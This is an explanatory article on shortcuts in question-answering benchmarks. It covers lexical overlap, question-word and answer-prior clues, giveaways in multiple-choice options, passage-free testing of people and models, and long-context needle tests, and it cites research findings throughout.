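# Shortcuts in question-answering benchmarks: clues in questions and answers, and tests that require evidence

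## What a question-answering score is meant to show

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure how well a computer system answers questions about a text, an image, a video or the world in general. A scoring rule compares each of the system's answers with the known answer, and papers and leaderboards report the average over all the questions. People mostly care about this score as a sign of a skill. They presume, for example, that a system that scores well on questions about short passages can read such passages.

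The importance of that step depends on why the question was asked. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) separates information-seeking questions, whose askers want to know the answer, from probing questions, whose askers already know it and want to test someone. A person who types a question into a search engine will be happy with a right answer however the system found it. The answer to a probing question is useful to the asker only as evidence of the skill being tested, and that evidence is weak if a system can produce the answer without the skill.

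### Items and formats

An item is one benchmark question together with its passage or image, its answer options if it has any, and its reference answer, the one that the benchmark's makers count as correct. Here is an invented passage:

> Ostrey built its first school with money from a miller's will. The school opened in 1874 with forty pupils. A storm later tore off the roof, and the village replaced it with slate.

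The same passage can serve several formats, and the format decides how far blind guessing gets.

| Format | Question | Expected output | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span from the passage | When did the school open? | The string "1874", marked in the text | Near zero |
| Multiple choice | When did the school open? (A) 1847 (B) 1874 (C) 1901 (D) 1910 | B | 25% |
| Yes/no | Did the school open before 1900? | Yes | 50% |
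| Free-form | How did the village pay for the school? | A phrase or sentence in the system's own words | Near zero |
| Open, with retrieval | When did Ostrey's first school open? (no passage) | "1874", after a search | Near zero |

Each format has a drawback. Span questions are easy to write, because the writer only has to mark the answer in the text, but as Rogers and colleagues point out, they leave out anything the text merely implies. Multiple choice allows such questions, but the writer must invent wrong options, called distractors, and if these are easy to rule out, the question can be answered by elimination rather than by understanding the text. Free-form answers suit almost any question but are hard to grade. Open questions also require the model to find the evidence, and they overlap with closed-book answering, where the model has no passage or search and must rely on what it learned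 in training.

### Scores and reference levels

Multiple-choice and yes/no items are usually scored by accuracy, the share of items answered correctly. When the answer is a word or phrase, scoring needs a rule for what counts as right. A widely used pair of rules comes from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), for which paid online workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers in the text. Exact match ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and gives an output 1 if it equals any reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer.

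Suppose the reference is "monsoon trough" and the output is "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the output has four words, the reference has two, and they share two. Precision, the share of the output's words that are in the reference, is 2/4. Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the output, is 2/2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

The exact-match score is 0. If a question has several reference answers, its F1 score is the highest among them, and the benchmark score is the average over all questions.

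Both rules compare strings, so they can misjudge answers. If the reference is "12 May 1887", the wrong answer "12 May 1878" also gets 0.67. A correct answer in different words can get zero. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, put general-knowledge questions to the language model Llama-3.1-70B and measured 32.3% F1. When they restricted its output to one accepted form for each possible answer, the same model reached 46.0%. Some of that gain may come from the restriction itself, which rules out answers that name nothing, but the gap is large for a change that taught the model no new facts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes using a second language model, instead of string comparison, to judge whether a free-form answer matches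 the reference. On two sets of hard exam questions, this method agreed with human graders better than multiple-choice scoring did, and it changed the ranking of several models.

A score means little without a reference level to compare it with. One reference level is random guessing, and the table above shows how much it varies. Another is always giving the most common answer, which often scores higher. If 70 of 100 yes/no items have the answer "yes", a program that always prints "yes" scores 70%. A system that scores 72% is then 22 points above chance but only two points above a program that has read nothing. A dataset's answer prior is how often each answer is correct, overall or for one type of question.

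Benchmark makers usually report a human score for comparison. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, against 1.3% and 4.3% for random guessing. The missing 23 points of exact match come mostly from differences in phrasing, as in the monsoon trough example, so they are weak evidence of how well people read. Systems caught up quickly. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best F1 on SQuAD passed the human score, by then put at 91.22, in September 2018 and was 95.38 in 2020.

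### From the score to the inference

A score alone cannot settle whether machines in 2018 read Wikipedia better than people did. Suppose a program's only rule is to answer questions that begin with "when" with the first four-digit number in the passage. On the Ostrey item, it returns "1874" for the question of when the school opened and gets full marks on exact match and F1. It also returns "1874" for the question of when the village replaced the roof, though the passage gives no date for that.

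Full marks show that the system's output matched the reference answer. We can only infer that the system found the sentence about the opening and connected it with the question, since the careful reader and the one-rule program could both give that answer. There are traces of the same problem in SQuAD. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for comparison scored 51.0% F1 overall, 72.1% where the answer was a date, and 31.2% where it was a verb phrase. They attributed its strength on dates and other numbers to the small number of plausible candidates that a passage usually contains. The model therefore had less need of the rest of the question in these cases, though this doesn't show that it ignored it.

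An artefact is a regularity that the making of a dataset leaves behind and that predicts the answer without the intended skill. A shortcut is a way of reaching the right answer that bypasses the skill. For example, if the passages behind a dataset's "when" questions mostly contain a single date, that pattern is an artefact, and returning the only date is the shortcut that exploits it. One such passage on its own would not be an artefact. Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension*, instead use "shortcut" for the statistical correlations themselves. Separating the two terms is useful because a shortcut need not depend on an artefact.

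### Three sources of success without the full input

A system may get an item right without the full input because of an artefact or general knowledge from training, or because it has seen the item before, and the output looks the same in every case.

General knowledge is enough to answer some questions without the passage, such as when Einstein was born. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compares small language models trained on ordinary text with the same models trained on anonymised text, testing both on SQuAD questions without the passages. The largest ordinary model, with about three billion parameters, got 39.7% right, while the same model trained on anonymised text got 1.9%. SQuAD has no answer options that could provide clues, so recall of facts probably explains nearly all of that difference.

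A model that has seen a test question before may have stored the question and its answer as a string without knowing much about the subject. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of school and professional subjects, are widely available online. This does not prove that any model memorised them, so the paper used a language model to rewrite 100 questions in two ways, once in entirely different words and once with the key names replaced by descriptions. A model that relies on familiar wording should do worse on the rewrites. But the second kind also requires the model to work out who or what each description refers to, so a lower score on those questions is not purely a sign of memorisation.

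The three need different treatment. An artefact is a fault in the dataset that its makers can repair, for instance by adding a second date to the Ostrey passage. Until they do, a high score may not carry over to a dataset without the regularity. Adding a date doesn't help when a system already knows the answer. In that case, researchers can replace real people and places with invented ones, or report the closed-book score next to the ordinary one. Whether they should depends on the test's purpose, because knowledge is a real ability and a general-knowledge quiz is supposed to reward it. An item that a model has already seen can no longer test that model, however well written it is, and the remedy is a new item that has never been public.

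Prior knowledge can also help a model in ways other than plain recall. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real entities in documents with fictitious ones, and models' scores fell. If the models had simply been reciting facts, their wrong answers should have been the real-world ones, but on reasoning questions this happened at rates of only 1.0% to 3.2%. Familiar names seem to make a passage easier to work with even when the model does use it.

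### People answering without the passage

Educational researchers knew about this problem long before SQuAD. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments with 197 college students, who answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard for ordinary test-takers tended to be hard without the passages too. The researchers concluded that scores on the task depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

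*Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions* (Powers and Wilson, 1993) examined how students answer reading questions without the passages. Able students in eight secondary schools answered questions like those planned for the revised SAT, then completed a questionnaire about their methods. They mostly chose answers that were consistent with the other questions in the set, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and answers together. These methods were also the most likely to succeed. *Testing Column* (Viadero, 1994) reports that the 350 students without passages scored above chance but below about 10,000 others who had read them, by as much as 21 percentage points on some items.

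Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, used this pooling of hints to defend the SAT. They showed that people guess a larger share of questions correctly when more of them belong to the same missing passage. They argued that taking the passage away makes people piece together clues in a way they otherwise would not, so the resulting scores exaggerate how much ordinary test-takers rely on such clues. They attributed the correlation that Katz and colleagues had found to people looking for a coherent theme whether or not they have the text. They concluded that the SAT reading test is "probably" valid.

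They have a point about the size of the effect, but their argument does not remove it. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a follow-up on the revised test, again found scores much better than chance and judged more than 60% of the items flawed. In *"Passageless" Administration of the Nelson–Denny Reading Comprehension Test*, Ready, Chaudhry and colleagues (2013) studied an exam that psychologists use to diagnose reading disorders in adults. Each of its two forms has 38 five-option questions, so random guessing would get about 8 right. Without the passages, 115 undergraduates averaged 16 to 17. Those with verbal comprehension scores above 120 got 18 or 19, and those at 100 or below got 13 or 14. The students guessed correctly far more often on science questions than on humanities questions, which suggests they used general knowledge.

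Good question-writing can prevent much of this. For *PoTeC*, a German corpus for studying eye movements in reading, people who had not read the texts scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. *STARC* (2020) requires, among other rules, that one wrong answer come from a misreading of the relevant lines and another from a different part of the passage. Without passages, people scored about 32% on questions written to these rules and about 39% on RACE, a set of English exam questions for Chinese school students. A language model trained for the task, also without passages, scored 37.2% on the STARC questions and 47.1% on RACE.

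The model and the people were both right on 18% of the RACE items, almost exactly the overlap expected if their guesses were unrelated (0.47 × 0.39 ≈ 0.18). *STARC* suggests that the model had picked up regularities in the training questions that people cannot easily see. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, found much closer agreement, but they tested only the 100 questions on which their passage-free system was most confident and the 100 on which it was least confident. Three graduate students, also working without the passages, got 92% of the first group right and 32% of the second. The two results are compatible if a model's most confident guesses rest on things that educated people know, such as which first names belong to girls, while many of its other correct guesses come from luck or from patterns that only show up across thousands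 of items.

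## Clues in the wording of questions

The conditions in which people write benchmark questions affect the wording. Workers who have the passage on screen reuse its words, and workers paid to write hundreds of questions fall into habits. A model can learn these artefacts in training.

### Words shared with the passage

Suppose a worker has to write a question about the second sentence of the Ostrey passage, "The school opened in 1874 with forty pupils." The easiest question to think of is probably "How many pupils did the school open with?" It shares "school", "pupils" and a form of "open" with that sentence, but only "school" with the sentence before it and nothing with the one after. A program can therefore find the right sentence by counting shared words. This sharing is usually called lexical overlap.

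SQuAD's question writers had the paragraph in front of them as they wrote. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) tested how well simple word matching works on 12 reading datasets. For each question, they reduced words to their stems, ignored common ones such as "the", and picked the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. In SQuAD, the chosen sentence contained the answer for 76% of the questions. BiDAF, a neural reading system that had once held the record on SQuAD, scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. When the researchers deleted the rest of the passage, its score on the first group rose slightly, to 82.8, so it didn't need the other sentences to do well on these questions.

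Copying explains only part of this. The table compares five of the datasets by what the question writers had seen. The last column is one divided by the number of sentences.

| Dataset | What the question writer had seen | Sentences per passage | Answer is in the most similar sentence | Rate for a random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage | 5.2 | 76% | 19% |
| NarrativeQA | The plot summary that serves as the passage | 27.6 | 53% | 4% |
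| NewsQA | A headline and a short summary | 30.3 | 46% | 3% |
| TriviaQA | No passage (trivia enthusiasts) | 28.5 | 21% | 4% |
| MS MARCO | No passage (search engine users) | 31.5 | 19% | 3% |

NewsQA's question writers never saw the article, and other workers looked for the answers in it afterwards. Even so, the sentence most similar to the question held the answer about 14 times as often as a random sentence would. In SQuAD, the most similar sentence held the answer 76% of the time, but that is only four times the random rate because the passages are short. Some overlap in wording is unavoidable, since a clear question and the sentence that answers it usually have to mention the same people and things. The trivia and search questions have less overlap, but still far more than chance would give.

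### Question words and answer types

The first word of a question often determines the type of answer, so a model can answer a "when" question by picking the only date in the passage. Sugawara and colleagues give an example from SQuAD, a question about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage has one date, November 2014, and BiDAF returned it even when the researchers cut the question down to the word "when".

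They ran the same test on whole datasets. On SQuAD, BiDAF scored 77.2 F1 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one, so the question word alone is rarely enough. The researchers also labelled samples by hand and found that only a small minority of SQuAD questions had a single possible answer in the passage. More often, a system can use the question word to pick out the dates and the shared words to choose among them.

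Sugawara and colleagues used both clues to split each dataset into easy and hard questions. They called a question hard if BiDAF, or a similar system for multiple choice, scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer lay outside the sentence most similar to the question. About 16% of SQuAD questions were hard, and BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on them.

Part of that drop was inevitable, because the researchers chose the hard questions partly by which ones the system got wrong. The effect is clear in MCTest, a set of multiple-choice questions about children's stories, where the system scored 4.3% on hard questions, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A system that mostly ignores the question will pick the same wrong option whether it is given two words of the question or all of them. The hand labels are better evidence of a real difference between the easy and hard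 questions. In SQuAD, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the hard ones, while background knowledge was needed for 23% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones. Ten of the 12 datasets showed this pattern.

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the truncation test with BERT, a stronger language model. They trained a separate copy on each of five datasets with full questions, then tested each copy on shortened questions. They also wrote a program that picks answers without interpreting the text. If the question begins with "who", it returns the first person named in the passage, for "when" the first date, for "where" the first place, and for "what" the first organisation, event or work of art. The table gives F1 scores.

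| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question | First-word program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

Oddly, BERT did better on SQuAD 2.0 with no question than with one word. This dataset includes questions that the passage does not answer, and a model gets full marks on those by declining to answer. With no question, BERT declined more often. Sen and Saffari's versions of the other four datasets also contain some unanswerable questions, so correct refusals may make up part of those scores too.

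### Asking before seeing the answer

The first word of a question helps BERT most on Natural Questions, which is surprising given where the questions came from. They were real Google searches, and workers looked for the answers on Wikipedia pages afterward. For TyDi QA, a dataset in 11 languages, paid writers saw only the opening of an article and asked a question it didn't answer. In both cases, the people asking didn't know the answer and couldn't copy the wording of a sentence they hadn't seen.

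People who write a question before seeing the text can't copy its wording, but they still use words like "when" and "who", which indicate the type of answer. Each question must then be paired with a text, and if a search engine does this, it favors pages that share words with the question.

The high score is also partly due to Sen and Saffari's set-up. In the original task, a system has to find the right paragraph on a Wikipedia page, but they gave BERT that paragraph, which is 96 words long on average. A paragraph that short seldom contains many people or dates.

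Sen and Saffari trained a model on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. On each dataset, the model trained on it scored highest, which suggests that training on one dataset does not teach a fully general reading skill. The SQuAD model scored 75.6 F1 on SQuAD's test questions but 48.7 on Natural Questions, and the Natural Questions model scored 73.5 on its own test questions but 53.5 on SQuAD.

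These drops are hard to interpret alone, partly because the datasets differ in answer length. Answers average two words in TriviaQA and 14 in QuAC, so even a model that reads well would lose points on one after training on the other. Which questions the models got right is better evidence, because differences in answer length cannot explain the pattern. The more of a question's words appeared in the passage, the more of the five models answered it correctly. When the question was unanswerable, though, high overlap led more models to give an answer where there was none.

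### Questions written to have no answer

For SQuAD 2.0, workers wrote about 50,000 plausible questions that the passage doesn't answer. They had the passage in front of them, and an easy way to write such a question is to add a negation to an answerable one. Sen and Saffari found that 85% of training-set questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable. In Natural Questions, where nobody set out to write unanswerable questions, the figures were 37% and 34%.

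They then negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and checked how often the models still gave the original answer. The Natural Questions model's answers changed little. It scored 68.9 F1 against the original answers, compared with 73.5 before the negation. The SQuAD model scored 2.0.

A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 could achieve that result by learning only that "never" means "no answer", so the result alone doesn't show that SQuAD 2.0 is the one dataset from which models learn about negation. To separate the two explanations, a test would need questions that contain "never" and that the passage does answer.

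### Templates and annotators' habits

Questions built from a template are even more repetitive. Researchers generated QAngaroo automatically from a database of facts, so its questions are database entries with the answer left blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". BiDAF scored 47.5 F1 when given only the first item of each entry, the relation (here "country_of_citizenship"), almost as high as the 49.3 it scored with the whole entry.

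Human writers are less regular, but a model can still learn their habits. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, studied two sets of five-option questions about videos, MovieQA and TVQA. They trained RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on only the questions and answer options. It correctly answered 37.3% of the MovieQA questions and 48.9% of the TVQA questions, where guessing gives 20%. The best systems that also used video and subtitles reached 48.9% on MovieQA and 72.4% on TVQA.

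When the researchers left RoBERTa's parameters unchanged and trained only a small component on top, the scores were just 22.5% and 30.8%. So most of the success came from adapting the language model to these datasets. The adapted model did nearly as well without the questions, so much of what it learned came from the answer options.

To find out whose habits these were, Yang and colleagues trained a separate model on the questions of each of the ten workers who had written the most for TVQA. They tested each model on further questions by the same worker and by the other nine. One worker's model got 90% right on that worker's own questions and 17% to 36% on the other workers' questions. Another worker's model got only 25% right on that worker's own questions.

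The researchers also trained a model on nine workers and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each worker in turn. Accuracy averaged about 42%, twice the rate for guessing, compared with 50.6% when all ten workers appeared in both training and testing. Personal habits thus account for perhaps a quarter of the model's advantage over chance, and the rest must come from what the workers had in common.

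The results only partly support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that tricks learned on one dataset do not work on the other. The model trained on TVQA got 33.5% on MovieQA, only four points less than the model trained on MovieQA. The gap was much larger on TVQA, where the model trained on MovieQA got 31.2% and the one trained on TVQA got 48.9%. Some of what the models learned was probably general, such as which explanations sound plausible. This would fit their finding that RoBERTa guessed "why" questions better than "who" questions on both datasets. The answer to a "why" question is usually a longer phrase, which leaves more room for clues than a character's name does.

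Recent models can answer some benchmark questions from the text alone, without training on the particular dataset. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gave several leading models only the questions and options from video benchmarks, and they answered 40% to 60% correctly, including lucky guesses. It also found that GPT-5-mini could answer 31% of the questions in a large training set for video models from the text alone, so a model could do fairly well on that training set while largely ignoring the video.

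### Which shortcuts models learn first

If only some questions in a dataset have a shortcut, a model could in principle learn to read by training on the others. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested this with pairs of items from SQuAD. They reworded each question by translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English, and kept it only if it shared few words with the answer sentence. The hard version of each item used the original passage. For the easy version, they deleted sentences from the passage so that only the answer sentence contained a name or date of the right type.

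One question asks when Luther graduated. The easy passage contains only one date, 1506, so the word "when" is enough to find the answer. The hard passage contains both 1501, when he entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree, so a reader has to work out which date answers the question.

BiDAF scored 69 F1 on the hard versions after training only on hard versions, and 55 when 90% of its training items were easy. In the Luther example, it still returned a date after mostly easy training but no longer connected "graduate" with receiving a degree. BERT scored higher overall and followed the same trend. The pairs rule out differences in topic or answer type as the cause, but the training set stayed the same size, so more easy items meant fewer hard ones, which may explain some of the decline.

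Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, asked what happens when several shortcuts work equally well. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions for which three different rules all led to the answer:

- look in the first sentence of the passage
- look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
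- return the only name or date of the right type

They then tested the models on questions where just one of these rules worked. Both models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, and most of that gain came within the first few hundred training steps. The models also did better when one of the other two rules worked than when none did, so they had learned a mixture of the rules.

To measure how easy each shortcut is to learn, Shinoda and colleagues used description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to someone who already has the questions and passages. The training data arrive in batches. Before each new batch, a model trains on all earlier ones and assigns a probability *p* to each correct answer in the new one. The total cost is

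L = Σ −log₂ *p*(correct answer | question and passage)

The total stays low when a model quickly becomes confident and correct. For BERT on SQuAD, it was 4,650 bits when only the first-sentence rule worked, 4,940 when only the shared-words rule worked, and 5,750 when only the answer-type rule worked. The gap was much wider on Natural Questions, with 6,280 bits for the first-sentence rule and about 12,000 for each of the others. RoBERTa on SQuAD was an exception because it learned the shared-words rule most easily.

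In multiple-choice datasets, the models first relied on overlap between an option and the text, but by the end of training they relied more on words that tend to appear in correct options.

The obvious way to stop a model from relying on a shortcut is to add training questions on which the shortcut fails. With the first-sentence rule, BERT did equally well on questions where the rule worked and where it failed once 70% of the training set consisted of such counterexamples. With shared words and answer types, at almost every proportion of counterexamples, it did better on questions where the shortcut worked. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that rebalancing the data is not enough for these two shortcuts. They may be right, but this gap does not prove that the model is still using the shortcut. Questions that share few words with their answer sentence are harder, so even a careful reader would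 probably do somewhat worse on them.

### Long texts without shared words

Lexical overlap became a concern again once language models could take in whole books. A common test for long inputs is the needle in a haystack, where researchers hide one sentence in a long irrelevant text and ask about it. If the question repeats the sentence's words, a model can find it with little more than word matching. *NoLiMa* (2025) introduced a version with almost no lexical overlap. In one example, the hidden sentence is that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is who cannot eat fish-based meals. A harder version replaces "fish-based meals" with "brandade", so the model must also know that brandade contains fish.

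These questions require some general knowledge, but the benchmark controls for this by first asking them with short texts. GPT-4o got 99.3% right with short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so it evidently had the knowledge and did worse because the text was longer. Ten of the 12 models in the original study fell below half their short-text score at 32,000 tokens.

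Using an ordinary needle test, *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the fact was placed, even in documents near its maximum input length. In the results that accompany Adobe Research's *NoLiMa*, however, the same model, with its reasoning mode off, dropped from 94.4% on short texts to 48.4% at 32,000 tokens.

Reasoning before answering helped but did not solve the problem in 2025. Adobe Research reports that on the ten hardest combinations of question and hidden sentence, the score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 100% to 58.5% at 32,000 tokens, and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.1% to 58.6%.

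Small models still have this weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the score of Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On another long-text question-answering task, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

Some larger models have mostly overcome it, at least for the simpler questions. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, hid NoLiMa's sentences in texts of up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens. On questions like the one about fish-based meals, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly every time at every length. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% at the shortest length to 56% at 700,000 characters, the longest it could take.

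On questions like the brandade one, GPT-5 scored between 88% and 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored between 56% and 94%, with no clear relation to length. Each score comes from only 16 cases, so one answer changes it by about six points. The cases cover only two associations, between vegans and fish and between lactose intolerance and milk, which are far more familiar than many of the links a reader has to make in a real document.

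## Clues in the answers and the answer options

A model can do well by learning which answers tend to be correct, even when the wording of the question contains no clues. Some answers are far more common than others, and in multiple-choice questions the correct option often looks different from the wrong ones.

### Answer priors in visual question answering

For questions of type t, the prior of an answer a is

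P(a | t) = (questions of type t with answer a) / (all questions of type t)

The type is usually the question's opening words, such as "what color is". A program that sees only the type does best by always giving the most common answer for it. Its accuracy is then

Σ P(t) × max P(a | t)

where P(t) is the share of questions of type t, the maximum is over answers, and the sum is over types. Suppose a benchmark has 60 questions about colours, of which 30 have the answer "white", and 40 that begin with "how many", of which 16 have the answer "2". The program gets 46% right. Answering "white" every time would get 30%.

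The best-known case is VQA, a dataset of about 614,000 questions that people asked about 204,000 images. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those beginning "How many". On questions beginning "Do you see a", a program that always answers "yes" scores 87%, because the question writers were looking at the picture and mostly asked about things in it.

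Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers to each question separately. If they had only made "yes" the answer to half of all yes/no questions across the dataset, a model could still have learned that the answer to "Is there a clock" is usually "yes" (98% of the time in VQA) and the answer to "Is the man standing" is usually "no" (69%). They showed workers a question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs.

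For 22% of the questions, the workers couldn't find a suitable image. Photographs of bananas that aren't yellow, for instance, are hard to find. In about 9% of cases, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as the old one.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) tested several systems on both versions and on VQA-CP, a rearranged dataset introduced in the paper. The table gives each system's accuracy in percent after training on the matching training set.

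| System | Sees the image | VQA v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | No | 35.1 | 32.1 | 8.8 |
| Neural network, question only | No | 48.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 |
| Neural Module Networks | Yes | 54.8 | 51.6 | 27.5 |
| Stacked Attention Networks | Yes | 55.9 | 52.0 | 25.0 |
| MCB, winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | Yes | 61.0 | 59.7 | 36.3 |

Balancing lowered the question-only network's score by only five points. Even with perfectly balanced pairs, such a system would still get a fair score, because if it gives the same answer for both images, it gets one of them right. A stricter rule gives credit only when both answers are right. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already paired clip-art scenes so that the same yes/no question had opposite answers, and *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) scored systems on such pairs.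 By that measure, a program that always gives the most common answer scores 0%, compared with about 50% when each scene counts separately.

For VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues kept the questions and images but changed which ones were for training and which for testing. They grouped questions with the same type and answer, then put each whole group in either the training set or the test set. *MUTANT* (2020) counts 65 question types. In VQA-CP v1, for example, the most common answer to "what sport" is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set. A program that repeats the most common training answer should score zero, and it gets a few points only because the people who supplied the reference answers sometimes disagreed.

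Every system that used the image scored more than 20 points lower on VQA-CP v2 than on VQA v2. On yes/no questions, MCB fell from 77.9% to 41.0%. A system that simply couldn't interpret the images would have answered about half of these questions correctly, so MCB was evidently carrying over answers from training.

These drops exaggerate the fault, though. When an image is unclear, it is sensible to give the usual answer, but VQA-CP penalises this because the usual answer in training is almost never right in testing. A model could also gain points by avoiding common training answers, without making better use of the images. Still, newer models had the same weakness. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested newer models, some of which had first trained on large collections of images and text, and all of their scores dropped by at least 22% from VQA v2 to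 VQA-CP.

### Yes/no questions and answer position

Biomedical benchmarks have a simpler version of the same problem. In PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about medical research abstracts, always answering "yes" scores 55.2%, well above the 33% expected from random guessing. "Yes" was also the usual answer in early rounds of BioASQ, a yearly competition on biomedical questions. Its organisers later adopted macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". If the answer to 80 of 100 questions is "yes", a program that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

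When the answer is a span of text, its position can also be a clue. Encyclopedia articles and news stories tend to put important facts first, and Shinoda and colleagues' models learned to look in the first sentence sooner than they learned other shortcuts. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT only on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence. It scored 37.5% on test questions with answers anywhere in the passage. They then repeated the training with the answers' likely position built in as a separate component, so that BERT itself was less likely to learn it, and the score rose to 81.6%. The passages and questions were the same, so most of the loss came from BERT's reliance on position rather than a lack of training examples.

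### What gives an option away

Cao, Pan and colleagues found in *Does Question Really Matter?* that many language models score far above chance on multiple-choice benchmarks when the question is missing. The models can only be using the options, and exam writers have long known how options give answers away.

Length is the most familiar clue. The correct option is often longer because making it strictly true can require details and qualifications, while a wrong option can be short and vague. Tone can also be a clue. In an example from WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*, a pupil tells a teacher about abuse at home, and the correct option, to report it at once through the school's official process, sounds more professional than the alternatives. Another of its examples has a grammar clue, since the question ends with "is an example of an" and only the correct option begins with a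 vowel.

Words like "always" and "never" make a wrong option easy to dismiss, because a single exception refutes it. "All of the above" tends to be correct, perhaps because writers think of it when they already have several true statements. Some clues are formatting errors. *Item Writing Flaws Contaminated One of the Most Widely Used AI Datasets*, a blog post by the software vendor QuestionWell, reports that correct options in MMLU-Pro, a widely used set of exam questions, often began with a stray space. Choosing the option with the space gave twice as many right answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry as random guessing.

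Three rules for finding such clues need no language model:

- choose the longest option
- choose the option that shares the most words with the question
- choose the option least similar to the others

Here is an invented item about the Ostrey passage: "How did the village pay for its first school?" In the table, the count of words shared with the question excludes common words such as "the". The similarity between two options is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, options A and B share four of six distinct words, so their similarity is 0.67.

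| Option | Words | Words shared with the question | Average similarity to the other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) With a tax on grain | 5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| (B) With a tax on wool | 5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| (C) With money that a miller left in his will | 9 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (D) With a school tax | 4 | 1 | 0.39 |

The correct answer, C, is the longest option. It is also the least like the others, because the writer based all three wrong options on the same idea, a tax. The shared-words rule picks D because of the word "school", so it fails here. One item proves little either way, so testing a benchmark for the artefact means running each rule on all the questions and checking whether it beats chance.

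Clues become much stronger when the right and wrong answers come from different writers. In HaluEval, a benchmark for spotting false answers, a language model wrote the false ones. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that these average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for the true answers. A program that labels every answer of more than 27 characters as false is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 62.6% of the time, even though it also had the question and a reference text. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw because 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples come from HaluEval.

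### The TruthfulQA case

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model is supposed to give the true answer instead of the popular one. It was designed for models to answer in their own words, so it lists several versions of many right and wrong answers to help graders recognise them. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which many researchers used, with one correct option among several of the wrong answers. Because some of these wrong answers are paraphrases of each other, a model can sometimes pick out the correct option by its difference from the rest.

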